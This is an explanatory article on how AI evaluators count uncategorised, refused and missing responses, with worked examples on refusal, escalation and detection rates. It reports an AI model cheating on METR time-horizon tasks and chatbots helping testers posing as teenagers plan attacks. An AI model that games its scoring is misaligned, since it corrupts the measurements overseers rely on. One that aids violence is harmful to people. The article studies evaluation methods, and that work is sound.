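Evaluators deal with uncategorised responses in four main ways. They can keep the responses in the total but in no other category, leave them out of the total, count them as refusals, or have a person label them. Suppose that 18 of model A's 30 uncategorised responses are readable but the judge declined to label them, and the other 12 are gibberish. A person reads the 18 and finds 10 refusals, 4 escalations and 4 cases of compliance.

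| Rule | Model A's refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Keep all 30 in the total only | 60/200 = 30.0% |
| Leave all 30 out | 60/170 = 35.3% |
| Count all 30 as refusals | 90/200 = 45.0% |
| Have a person label the 18, and keep the other 12 in the total only | 70/200 = 35.0% |

Uncategorised responses can be kept in the total. Dahir does this for the Somali responses, so Gemma's 60 refusals out of 100 give a rate of 60%. This rate measures how often a user who sends a harmful request gets a recognisable refusal. Unclear answers belong in the total because the user received them, but they don't count as refusals. Dahir also reports Gemma's rate among interpretable responses, which is 60/70, or 85.7%. This second rate measures how often Gemma refuses when its response is intelligible.

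The rule works less well when the judge fails to label a readable response. Keeping that response in the total counts it as a non-refusal, even though nobody has checked whether the model refused.

**Leaving them out and reporting how many there were.** Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, used this rule in a study of social bias. The models had to say which of two social groups was, for example, more trustworthy. A response was "unfair" if it chose a group, "fair" if it declined or hedged, and otherwise unclassifiable. The study tested whether switching off certain attention heads, which are small components inside a language model, would make it less biased. The unfairness rate was

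unfair / (unfair + fair).

In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 70.8% to 58.2%. However, switching off the components had damaged the model's ability to answer, and 25 of the 80 responses (31%) were unclassifiable. Alam rejected this apparent success because it exceeded a limit of 20% unclassifiable responses.

An earlier version of the analysis counted unclassifiable responses as "not unfair". For this test, that would have lowered the rate to about 40% (32 of 80) and made the damage look like an even bigger improvement. Excluding those responses avoids counting them as "not unfair", but the rate among the remaining 55 still fell misleadingly. Exclusion can bias a rate whenever the excluded responses differ from the rest, so a limit on their number is a sensible extra safeguard.

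The 20% limit is a matter of judgement, and Alam doesn't apply it to every result. When the models had to reason step by step, 20 of 60 responses from Qwen and 24 of 60 from Llama were unclassifiable. The paper still reports unfairness rates for this condition, though it lists the missing labels as a limitation. For Qwen, the main comparison holds despite the missing labels. Its unfairness rate was 22.5% with reasoning and 80.0% without, and even if all 20 unclassifiable responses had been unfair, the rate with reasoning would have been only 48%.

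The rule is easiest to defend when few responses are missing and the cause is unrelated to what the model wrote, such as a random network failure. Refusals by a judge weaken the case for it, because they are probably more common with some kinds of content than others.

*RefusalBench* counts empty and filtered responses as refusals in a separate test of 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. In that test, a program identifies other refusals by searching the first 600 characters of the response for strong refusal phrases.

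All four Anthropic models refused every prompt in this test, and all 300 refusals were filter blocks. An evaluator who excluded responses without text would have had no results for these models. Including these responses in the total without counting them as refusals would have been worse, because the models would have had a 0% refusal rate on dangerous requests they never answered.

Counting an empty output as a refusal is reasonable when the prompts are plainly harmful and a status code shows that a filter blocked the response. Without the code, the empty output could just as well come from a crash, and a model that crashed on every harmful prompt would get a perfect score. On harmless prompts, the same crashes would count as over-refusal. An evaluator who can't tell blocks from crashes could instead report a "no usable answer" rate, which is accurate in both cases.

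When a judge fails to label a readable response, the best choice is to send it to a person, because the evaluator then doesn't have to guess the label. A person can't label gibberish, so the evaluator still needs another rule for responses that remain unclear. Human labelling also costs more as the number of failures grows. A cheaper approach is to try a second judge first and send a person only the responses that both judges fail to label. Ideally, the person doesn't know which model or test condition produced each response.

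### Choosing the rule before seeing the results

The table for model A has refusal rates from 30% to 45%, all from the same 200 responses. An evaluator who picks a rule after seeing these numbers could choose the one that makes the model look best, perhaps without meaning to. The safest approach is to decide in advance how to treat each kind of uncategorised response and to write down the exact formula for the rate. Fixing the prompts and the rubric before the study begins isn't enough. *RefusalBench* did both and still ended up with more than one definition of "strict refusal".

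Sometimes a judge fails in a way nobody anticipated. In a follow-up test, the same researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. They replaced two of their original judges because not all of them were available. One replacement, Writer's Palmyra X5, applied the label "non-responsive" to 58.1% of the responses it judged. The other two judges applied it to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same responses. The researchers looked at the affected responses and found long technical answers.

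They had planned to count non-responsive answers as refusals but dropped them from the count after discovering the fault. Dropping them reversed the result for DeepSeek R1. The table compares the model's responses without a system prompt and with one that told it to refuse when in doubt. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| DeepSeek R1 | No system prompt | Told to refuse when in doubt |
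|---|---|---|
| Direct or indirect refusals | 27 | 56 |
| Non-responsive | 141 | 83 |
| Full or partial compliance | 12 | 41 |
| All responses | 180 | 180 |
| Refusal rate if non-responsive answers count as refusals | 93.3% | 77.2% |
| Refusal rate if they count only in the total | 15.0% | 31.1% |
| Refusal rate if they are left out | 69.2% | 57.7% |

Under the original rule, telling R1 to refuse seemed to make it refuse less. The researchers attribute this to the faulty judge, which made the most errors on the long reasoning that R1 produced without a system prompt. Under the new rule, the instruction seems to double the refusal rate, which they interpret as R1 following the instruction. But the new rule keeps the mislabelled answers in the total, so each counts as not refused. There were many more of these answers without a system prompt, so they lower that refusal rate more. When they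 are left out, the refusal rate is again lower with the instruction than without it.

The researchers were right to distrust the judge's labels, and they disclosed the change and published the data for both definitions. But none of the three rules can show how R1 responded to the instruction, because 78% of the responses in one condition and 46% in the other have no reliable label. A working judge or a person would have to read those 224 responses again and label them.

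## How the choice of denominator changes a rate

Even when everyone agrees on the labels, an evaluator has to choose what to divide each count by. Model A's 30 escalated responses can give at least three different escalation rates.

| Denominator | Calculation | Escalation rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 30/200 | 15.0% | How often does someone who sends prompts like these get a recognisable escalation? |
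| Categorised responses | 30/170 | 17.6% | Among the responses that the evaluator could categorise, how many were escalations? |
| Responses that did not comply | 30/90 | 33.3% | When the model doesn't simply do what was asked, how often does it bring in a human? |

The all-response rate is the most useful for planning. A company that receives 1,000 similar prompts a day can expect about 150 recognisable escalations. The categorised-only rate would give 176, which is too many unless some of the uncategorised responses are really escalations.

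The 33.3% rate can rise even if the number of escalations stays the same. If model A complied with 30 of the 40 prompts that now get an explained refusal, the rate would rise to 30/60, or 50%, while escalations would still be 15% of all responses. The denominator "responses that did not comply" is also ambiguous. The 90 responses in the table are known refusals and escalations, but an evaluator who included everything outside the "complied" row would divide by 120 and get 25%.

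### A second model and a reversed ranking

Model B in the next table is a different fictional model from the one in the example about judge errors. It also gave 200 responses, but 60 of them are uncategorised.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 80 | 60 |
| Explained refusal | 40 | 38 |
| Silent refusal | 20 | 15 |
| Escalated | 30 | 27 |
| Uncategorised | 30 | 60 |
| Escalation rate, all responses | 15.0% | 13.5% |
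| Escalation rate, categorised responses | 17.6% | 19.3% |
| Escalation rate, responses that did not comply | 33.3% | 33.8% |

Model A has the higher escalation rate among all responses, but model B has the higher rate among categorised responses, so each developer could truthfully claim the higher rate. The ranking reverses because model B has only 3 fewer escalations than model A but 30 fewer categorised responses.

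The same reversal occurs in Dahir's Somali results, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 7 of 100 harmful requests and Aya-23-8B refused 5. Among responses clear enough to label, 7 of Llama's 19 (36.8%) and 5 of Aya's 9 (55.6%) were refusals. Leaving out the unclear responses also made the comparison much less precise, because nine responses are far too few to rank a model on.

### How large the bias is

The error from each denominator depends on what the uncategorised responses really were. Suppose that the labels on the categorised responses are correct, and let

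- u be the share of all responses that are uncategorised,
- r be the categorised-only rate,
- q be the share of uncategorised responses that truly belong in the category.

The true rate is a weighted average of the two groups:

true rate = (1 − u) × r + u × q.

The all-response rate counts only the cases that the evaluator recognised, so it equals (1 − u) × r. Subtracting the true rate gives

all-response rate − true rate = −u × q.

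The all-response rate is therefore too low by u × q, and it is correct only if none of the uncategorised responses belong in the category (or if there are no uncategorised responses). For the categorised-only rate, the same subtraction gives

r − true rate = u × (r − q).

This rate is too high if the category is rarer among the uncategorised responses than among the categorised ones, and too low if it is more common. Leaving out the uncategorised responses gives an unbiased rate only if the category is equally common in both groups (q = r).

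The formulas also show that the all-response rate is closer to the truth when q is less than half of r, and the categorised-only rate is closer when q is more than half of r. The two errors are the same size when q is exactly half of r. For model A's escalations, half of r is about 9%, so leaving out the 30 uncategorised responses gives the better estimate if at least 3 of them were escalations.

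In the earlier example, a person read model A's uncategorised responses and found 10 refusals, 4 escalations, 4 cases of compliance and 12 pieces of gibberish. Treating the gibberish as belonging to none of the other categories gives these results:

| Category | All-response rate | Categorised-only rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 40.0% | 47.1% | 42.0% |
| Refused, explained or silent | 30.0% | 35.3% | 35.0% |
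| Escalated | 15.0% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

Leaving out the 30 responses hardly affects the refusal rate, because refusals were about as common among them (10 of 30) as among the rest (60 of 170). But it overstates the compliance rate by 5 percentage points, because only 4 of the 30 complied. An evaluator who checked only the refusal rate could wrongly conclude that leaving them out hardly affects any category.

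Because 6% of responses were gibberish, the true rates for the three categories add up to only 94%. The categorised-only rates add up to 100%, so together they must overstate the true rates by 6 percentage points.

### When the uncategorised share differs

In a comparison of two models' all-response rates, the bias cancels out if u × q is the same for both models. With categorised-only rates, it cancels out if u × (r − q) is the same. Either is unlikely when one model has twice as many uncategorised responses as the other.

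Models A and B show what happens if q is the same for both but u is not. Model A has 30 uncategorised responses and model B has 60, so every increase in q adds twice as much to model B's true escalation rate:

- If none of the uncategorised responses are escalations, the true rates are 15.0% for model A and 13.5% for model B.
- If 10% are, both true rates are 16.5%.
- If 20% are, the rates are 18.0% and 19.5%.

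The ranking therefore depends on whether more or less than a tenth of the uncategorised responses are escalations. Someone has to read those responses to find out, because the answer can't be determined from the 200 responses' existing labels or from a significance test on them. This share, q, may also differ between the models, for example if model A's missing labels come from a judge that refuses to answer and model B's come from answers cut short by a length limit.

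Comparing two versions of the same model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an update to model A changes nothing except that a technical fault now makes 30% of its outputs unreadable, at random, instead of 15%. Its all-response escalation rate would fall from 15.0% to about 12.4%, which might look like a change in the model's tendency to escalate. The categorised-only rate would stay at about 17.6%, so it would be the better measure of that tendency here.

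The opposite happens when the update affects which prompts get a usable answer. If the new version returned gibberish only on prompts where the old one escalated, the categorised-only rate would fall even though the model behaved the same on every other prompt. The evaluator therefore needs the uncategorised share for each model and condition, and some idea of what caused it, before comparing either kind of rate.

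### When refusals remove cases from the denominator

The bias can be very large when a model's own refusals determine which cases count. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested whether language models can screen protein sequences for hazards, using 482 "toxin proxies", which are safe stand-ins for dangerous sequences, and 362 benign sequences. A model could allow a sequence, flag it or call for it to be refused, or it could decline to judge the sequence.

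Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 of the toxin proxies but only 24 of the benign sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 399 toxin proxies and 136 benign sequences. The detection rate, the share of toxin proxies that the model identified as hazardous, depends almost entirely on how refusals are counted. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues publish the rates in the top two rows of the table, and the rates in the bottom row can be calculated from the same counts.

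| Rule for sequences that the model declined to judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 32/114 = 28.1% | 2/83 = 2.4% |
| Count them as detected hazards | 400/482 = 83.0% | 401/482 = 83.2% |
| Count them as missed hazards | 32/482 = 6.6% | 2/482 = 0.4% |

Opus looks more than ten times as good as Sonnet if the evaluator leaves out refusals, but the two look equally good if refusals count as detections. Under the second method, Opus still does better on benign sequences, raising a false alarm on 8.0% of them compared with 37.6% for Sonnet.

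Excluding refusals would give an unbiased detection rate for Opus only if it would also have identified 28.1% of the toxin proxies it declined to judge. There is little reason to expect this. Opus declined 76% of the toxin proxies and 7% of the benign sequences, so whether a sequence gets a verdict evidently depends partly on the sequence itself, or on how Opus or a filter interpreted it. The 114 toxin proxies that Opus did judge are probably not typical.

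Counting refusals as detections is also a problem, because a refusal doesn't establish that the model screened the sequence. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues describe a refusal as a policy response correlated with hazard. The 83.0% figure is still the relevant one for a laboratory that blocks every order without a clear "allow", because the laboratory would stop the refused sequences too. None of the three rates is a good measure of whether Opus can recognise a toxin.

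The team also ran a smaller test with 100 toxin proxies and 100 benign sequences, but 65 calls to DeepSeek-v4-flash produced no recorded response. The published rates are consistent with 31 missing toxin proxies and 34 missing benign sequences. DeepSeek detected 54 of the remaining 69 toxin proxies, or 78%. Counting the missing calls as "allow" lowers this to 54%.

If the 31 calls failed at random, q = r and the 78% is unbiased. The 54% would be too low by 0.31 × 78%, or about 24 points, which is the whole gap between the two rates. The even split between toxins and benign sequences makes random failure more plausible, but the missing toxins could still have been unusual in some other way, such as being longer.

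### Error rates before and after training

Refusals can also affect comparisons of model accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer replies and compared their errors before and after. They used 500 questions from each of three sets and all 125 from a fourth. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the error rate rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

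Training of this kind could change how often a model answers as well as how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions, gets 40 wrong and declines the 100 hardest. After training, it answers all 500 and gets the same 40 wrong, plus 50 of the 100 it had declined.

| Rule for declined questions | Error rate before training | Error rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 40/400 = 10% | 90/500 = 18% |
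| Count them as errors | 140/500 = 28% | 90/500 = 18% |
| Keep them in the total, but not as errors | 40/500 = 8% | 90/500 = 18% |

The error rate rises by 8 points when declined questions are left out, although the model does no worse on any question it answered before. If declined questions count as errors, the same training seems to make the model better. The increase from 40 wrong answers to 90 matters to a user who would act on a wrong medical answer, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to lost knowledge.

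Ibrahim and colleagues checked refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and found that the warm and original models refused at similar rates. This suggests that the training hadn't weakened the models' safeguards. It is weaker evidence of how often the models decline ordinary medical questions, because a model can become more willing to guess a diagnosis without becoming more willing to help with a crime.

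The researchers also trained two of the models to be colder, using the same conversations. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which is good evidence that fine-tuning alone did not cause the errors. But a colder style could also change how often a model answers. The most direct check is to publish the number of scored answers behind each error rate and compare the versions on the questions that all of them answered.

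### Severity escalation and the mix of prompts

A rate can also change because the evaluator divides by a different set of prompts. One example is the rate of severity escalation, in which a response is more harmful than its prompt.

In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) collected 1,250 prompts and the responses from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Human annotators rated the severity of each prompt and response as safe, low, medium or high for four kinds of harm. From prompt to response, severity rose in 3.20% of all pairs and fell in 61.04%. It fell in 89.3% of the pairs with harmful prompts.

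These percentages are enough to work out the counts:

| | Severity fell | Severity stayed the same | Severity rose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts | 0 | 364 | 32 | 396 |
| Harmful prompts | 763 | 83 | 8 | 854 |
| All prompts | 763 | 447 | 40 | 1,250 |

The 61% is lower than the 89.3% because its denominator includes 396 safe prompts, and a response can't be less harmful than a safe prompt. The 89.3% better describes how the models handle harmful requests. Even so, 18 of the 763 responses that were less harmful than their prompts were still harmful to some degree.

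The share of pairs where severity stayed the same, about 36%, is even easier to misread as the share of harmful prompts that drew an equally harmful response. Of these 447 pairs, 364 were safe prompts with safe responses. The other 83 were harmful prompts that drew an equally harmful response, and they make up only 9.7% of the harmful prompts.

The overall severity escalation rate also combines two very different rates. Severity rose for 32 of the 396 safe prompts (8.1%) and for 8 of the 854 harmful ones (0.9%). Part of this difference comes from the scale, because a safe prompt has three levels above it and a prompt already at the highest level has none. The annotators rated 29 of the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts as low severity and 3 as medium.

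Hu and colleagues also report that 80% of the escalations (32 of 40) began with a safe prompt. Developers can use this figure to decide where to look for escalations, and it means that a filter that checks only prompts would miss most of them. The 8.1%, by contrast, is the chance that a safe prompt in the collection leads to an escalation.

The contrast is sharper within a single kind of harm. For violence, Hu and colleagues report that 42.4% of harmful responses (14 of 33) came from prompts without violent content. But there were 1,020 such prompts, so 1.4% of them led to a harmful response. Reading 42.4% as the risk that such a prompt leads to violent content would overstate the risk by a factor of about thirty.

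These overall rates don't apply to everyday use, because Hu and colleagues designed the collection to cover every level of severity. If 99% of prompts were safe and the rates within each group stayed the same, severity would rise in 8.0% of all exchanges and fall in only 0.9%, with no change in the models. The 8.1% probably wouldn't hold for everyday prompts either, since annotators wrote these prompts for a study of sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence, and a request for a recipe gives a model fewer chances to add something harmful.

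### First steps and whole runs

An agent's refusal rate depends on whether the evaluator counts single steps or whole runs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. The tasks all broke Chinese regulations or laws in some way, such as by spreading scams or posting abuse. They measured refusals in three tests:

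- First step: the agent sees the phone's home screen and the task, and chooses one action.
- Recorded run: the agent sees screenshots from a run that a person carried out, and chooses the next action at each step. The test ends as soon as it refuses or departs from the recording.
- Live run: the agent carries out the task on a real phone, and a person blocks any action that would cause harm.

The table shows the refusal rates for the five agents that took all three tests.

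| Agent's model | First step (1,381 tasks) | Recorded run (144 tasks) | Live run (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium | 37.9% | 38.2% | 76.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 10.0% | 10.3% | 22.0% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that a first-step test underestimates how often agents refuse, because an agent may start a task and refuse partway through. This is plausible, but the set of tasks also shrinks from 1,381 to 50 when the unit changes, and agents could refuse those 50 tasks more often anyway.

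Their results roughly separate the effect of changing the set of tasks from the effect of running them live. On the 50 shared tasks, the recorded and live tests gave the same refusal label in 89.6% of the 250 cases (five agents with 50 tasks each), with a kappa of 0.65. The agents refused 55 times in the live test, and the agreement figures imply 33 or 35 refusals in the recorded test, which is 13% or 14%. Moving from 144 tasks to 50 therefore raised the average rate by 3 or 4 points, and moving from recorded to live runs raised it by another 8 or 9, so most of the increase comes from how the test works rather than from the choice of tasks.

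The recorded test probably misses refusals because runs can end early. GPT-5.4-medium refused 38.2% of the recorded tasks and completed 6.3%, so more than half ended in some other way, usually because the agent did something different from the person in the recording or stopped too soon. An agent that would have refused at the fifth step doesn't reach it if it taps the wrong button at the third. In the live test, where GPT-5.4-medium could take its own route, only 18% of its runs ended in neither refusal nor completion.

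The recorded test checks one step at a time but calculates its refusal rate per run. Calculating it per step would give much lower rates. GPT-5.4-medium refused 38 of 50 live tasks, or 76%. If its runs had averaged ten steps, the rate per step would be 38 in 500, or 7.6%. A run ends when the agent refuses, so it can contain at most one refusal, and the rate per step would fall further if the agent took more steps before refusing. The rate per run is more useful for knowing whether the harmful task gets done, while the step at which an agent refuses shows how much it did before refusing.

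### Counting only the final questions

The stage of a conversation matters for chatbots too. In March 2026, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten chatbots. The testers posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland who seemed to be planning violent attacks. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, they used 18 scenarios and collected 720 responses.

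The best-known finding is that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. According to Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*, a Romanian account of the test, this figure covers only the responses to the last two of the testers' four questions. The testers first suggested a troubled state of mind, then asked about past violence, and finally asked about specific targets and weapons.

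The total of 720 could be ten chatbots times 18 scenarios, multiplied either by four questions or by two accounts and two final questions. Each chatbot would have given 36 final answers in the first case and 72 in the second.

The published percentages suggest a denominator of 72 rather than 36. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses. That fits 55 out of 72, but no whole number out of 36 gives 76%, since 27 gives 75% and 28 gives 78%. If the 76% covers answers to the final questions, as the main finding does, then all 720 responses are final answers, and the total leaves out about as many earlier ones.

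Including those earlier answers could have changed the headline. Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, which would be 72 and 70 of 72. If the denominator included the earlier answers and none of them counted as help, those rates would fall to 50% and 49%, and no chatbot would have helped in more than half of its responses.

CCDH and CNN reasonably focused on the final questions, which ask for help with an attack. The resulting rate measures how a chatbot responds to someone who has already given several warning signs. It doesn't measure how often teenagers who use the chatbot get such help, and quoting it as a share of all conversations would be misleading.

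Counting conversations instead of answers can give a different rate. Suppose a chatbot has 36 conversations with two final answers each, and half of the 72 answers give help. If both answers in a conversation always match, 18 conversations (50%) contain help. If each conversation has one helpful answer and one refusal, all 36 (100%) do. A parent might reasonably prefer the conversation rate, because one answer with a target's address is enough to be dangerous.

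The "eight of ten" figure counts chatbots, so a chatbot that helped in 51% of responses has the same weight as Perplexity. beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, which republishes CCDH's summary, describes the eight as "typically willing" to assist, a phrase that covers a wide range of rates. According to ASIS International, Claude's refusals often included details of a crisis line, so many of them would count as escalations in model A's table.

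### Runs in which the model cheated

How an evaluator treats a few awkward cases can have an even larger effect when the published figure isn't a percentage. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, publishes a "time horizon" for each model. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks of the length that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

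In some of the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated. In June 2026, METR gave three results for it, depending on how those runs count:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest. A hypothetical example shows how the way cheating is counted can make such a large difference. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% (3/10) if cheating counts as failure, 50% (3/6) if those four runs are excluded, and 70% (7/10) if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length would be beyond the model's 50% time horizon in the first case, exactly at it in the second and well within it in the third. If the success rate falls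 only slowly as tasks get longer, tasks have to be much longer before it drops from 70% to 50%.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model delivers honest work, which is what most users would want to know. It may understate what the model can do, because the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have succeeded on them as often as on the others, or q = r in the notation above. If it cheats mainly on tasks that it can't otherwise complete, q is lower than r and the 71-hour horizon is too long. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can satisfy the scoring program, so the resulting horizon of over 270 hours is no evidence that it can do more than a month of skilled work.

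## Estimating and reporting rates when some responses are uncategorised

An evaluator who can't find out what the uncategorised responses were can still work out how much they could change a rate. Model A's escalation rate is lowest if none of its 30 uncategorised responses were escalations, which gives 30/200, or 15%. It is highest if all of them were, which gives 60/200, or 30%. Statisticians call these limits worst-case bounds. They require no assumption about the 30 responses, but they do depend on the labels for the other 170 being correct.

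### Worst-case bounds

If u is the uncategorised share and r is the categorised-only rate, the true rate lies between

(1 − u) × r and (1 − u) × r + u.

The lower bound is the all-response rate, and the distance between the bounds is always u. Model B has 60 uncategorised responses, so its escalation rate could be anywhere from 13.5% to 43.5%. The two models' ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the labels which model escalates more often. Model A's rate could be anywhere from 28.5 percentage points below model B's to 16.5 points above it. That range is 45 points wide, the sum of the two uncategorised shares.

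The range for a conditional rate can be wider than u, because the uncategorised responses can change its denominator as well as its numerator. Silent refusals make up 20 of model A's 60 refusals, or 33%. That share would fall to 20/90 (22%) if all 30 uncategorised responses were explained refusals, and rise to 50/90 (56%) if they were all silent refusals.

The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. The field is now called partial identification, because the data narrow the answer only to a range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this problem from statistical error. A larger sample reduces statistical error but also contains more missing data, so the bounds stay just as far apart.

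A common objection is that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of surveys with missing answers, but by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly criticises bounds on treatment effects because they often include zero. The bounds on the difference between models A and B also include zero.

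Manski replies that researchers should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like. Narrowing the range requires either more data about the missing cases or an assumption, and a conclusion that relies on an assumption is only as credible as that assumption. This seems right for models A and B. The bounds are wide because 30% of model B's responses have no label, and publishing 13.5% or 19.3% alone would hide that.

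Bounds are also narrow when few responses are missing. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested models that recommend homes to rent and got usable output from 96.5% of 9,945 calls. In 39.0% of the recommendations, the model had passed over a home that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. Whatever the missing outputs would have been, the rate across all calls would be between about 38% and 41%.

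Wide bounds can still be enough to answer some questions. A company that requires an escalation rate of at least 10% can accept both models, whatever the uncategorised responses were. Alam's result for Qwen with step-by-step reasoning also held in the worst case. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how wording affects models' probability estimates, uses the same kind of check. It fills each gap with the value least favourable to its conclusion and gives its strongest verdict only if the conclusion still holds.

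### Reading a random sample

The best way to narrow the bounds is to read some of the uncategorised responses. Suppose a person reads 15 of model A's 30, chosen at random, and finds 3 escalations. The share of uncategorised responses that are really escalations, q, is then about 0.2, and the estimated escalation rate is

(30 + 0.2 × 30) / 200 = 18%.

Survey researchers do something similar with people who don't respond. *Standard Definitions* (2023), the rulebook of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), explains how to count them when researchers follow up only a random half. Each person in that half counts twice, and the rest aren't counted. Weighted this way, the 3 escalations in model A's sample count as 6.

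A sample of 15 still leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 30 responses could contain as few as 3 escalations, if the reader happened to find them all. If they contained 12, a random sample of 15 would include 3 or fewer about 3% of the time. The hypergeometric distribution, which applies to draws from a small, fixed set, gives a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 12 escalations. The corresponding interval for model A's overall rate is 16.5% to 21.0%, which includes the true rate of 17.0% from the earlier example.

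The same sample gives a less precise estimate for uncategorised responses that model A might give in future. If the 15 are a sample from a very large number of such responses, the 95% interval for q runs from 7% to 45%.

If the evaluator read a random 15 of model B's 60 uncategorised responses and found 3 escalations, the estimate for model B would be 19.5%, with an interval from 15.5% to 26.5%. That interval overlaps with model A's, so the evaluator still couldn't rank the models. Reading all 90 uncategorised responses would probably take a few hours, and would remove the sampling uncertainty for these two sets of responses.

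The sample has to be random, because a reader who picks the shortest or clearest responses will learn little about the others. As before, gibberish stays in the total but counts as not escalated.

### Missing at random, and when to fill in labels

Without reading more responses, an evaluator can narrow the bounds only by making an assumption about why labels are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

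- Missing completely at random: whether a response has a label has nothing to do with its content or the prompt, as with a random network failure.
- Missing at random: the chance of a missing label depends only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as the type of prompt. Among responses to the same type of prompt, those with and without labels behave alike.
- Missing not at random: the chance of a missing label depends on what the response was, even among similar prompts. A judge that refuses to label the most harmful answers causes this.

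Manski uses "missing at random" more strictly, to mean that missing and observed outcomes follow the same distribution, so q = r for a single category.

*Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), which had language models fill in questionnaires, gives an example of fairly harmless missing data. Whether an answer was missing depended on the item's position in the questionnaire. The researchers judged position to be unrelated to the answers, so they treated the data as missing completely at random.

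Imputation means filling in missing labels. Suppose 100 of model A's prompts were plain and 100 were jailbreaks, with the following results.

| | Plain prompts | Jailbreak prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Other categories | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Uncategorised | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Escalation rate, categorised responses | 13.0% | 23.1% | 17.6% |

Labels are missing much more often for jailbreaks, so they are probably not missing completely at random. If they are missing at random within each type of prompt, the evaluator can apply an escalation rate of 13.0% to the 8 uncategorised responses of one type and 23.1% to the 22 of the other. This adds about 6 escalations and gives an overall rate of 18.1%.

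This is justified if the evaluator knows what caused the missing labels, has recorded the cause, and has good reason to think it is unrelated to a response's category within each group. The evaluator can't test the last condition from the existing labels, but can test it by having a person read a sample of responses.

A cruder method fills every gap with the most common answer. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals and unreadable answers from its main analysis, then applies this method as a check. For model A, the method would count all 30 uncategorised responses as compliance. The compliance rate would be 55%, its upper bound, and every other category would be at its lower bound. The method is therefore a poor way to estimate the rate of a rare category such as escalation.

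Data missing because a model refused are particularly unlikely to be missing at random, because a safety refusal normally depends on the content of the request. In the protein screening study described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge toxin proxies far more often than benign sequences. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless lists safety refusals, alongside slow connections and rate limits, as causes of data missing completely at random.

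Some studies use weighting instead of imputation, giving more weight to labelled responses whose recorded features resemble those of the missing ones. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, had API failures in 28% of the relevant data and found that the failures were probably not completely random. Its main result is a reduction in a measure of failure between two conditions.

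| Treatment of missing data in *MIRROR* | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 72.9% |
| Weight the remaining data | 72.9% |
| Count it as incorrect | 55.5% |
| Allow a moderate departure from missing at random | 12.3% to 77.8% |

Weighting corrects only for differences in features that the researchers recorded, so the match between the first two rows does not prove that the missing data are harmless. The last row shows how much an unrecorded difference could affect the result. The reduction stays above zero in every row, so the direction of the result is much better supported than its size.

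### How missing answers affect the AMEL result

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) is a thorough example of these checks. The study tested whether a model used as a judge changes its verdicts after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers in the same conversation. Twelve models judged code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges. A program then tried to extract a yes or no from each response and failed on 5,965 of 84,088 (7.09%).

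| Group | Share with no readable yes or no |
|---|---|
| **By model** | |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.05% |
| The other nine models combined | 3.2% |
| **By condition** | |
| Fresh conversation | 9.71% |
| After mostly "no" answers | 6.29% |
| After mostly "yes" answers | 7.38% |
| After an even mix | 6.96% |

Temkit used a chi-squared test to check whether the rate of missing answers differed between conditions by more than chance would produce. It did (p < 10⁻²⁰), so the answers were not missing completely at random. Claude Opus 4.6's failures didn't vary significantly between conditions, and Temkit describes them as roughly missing at random.

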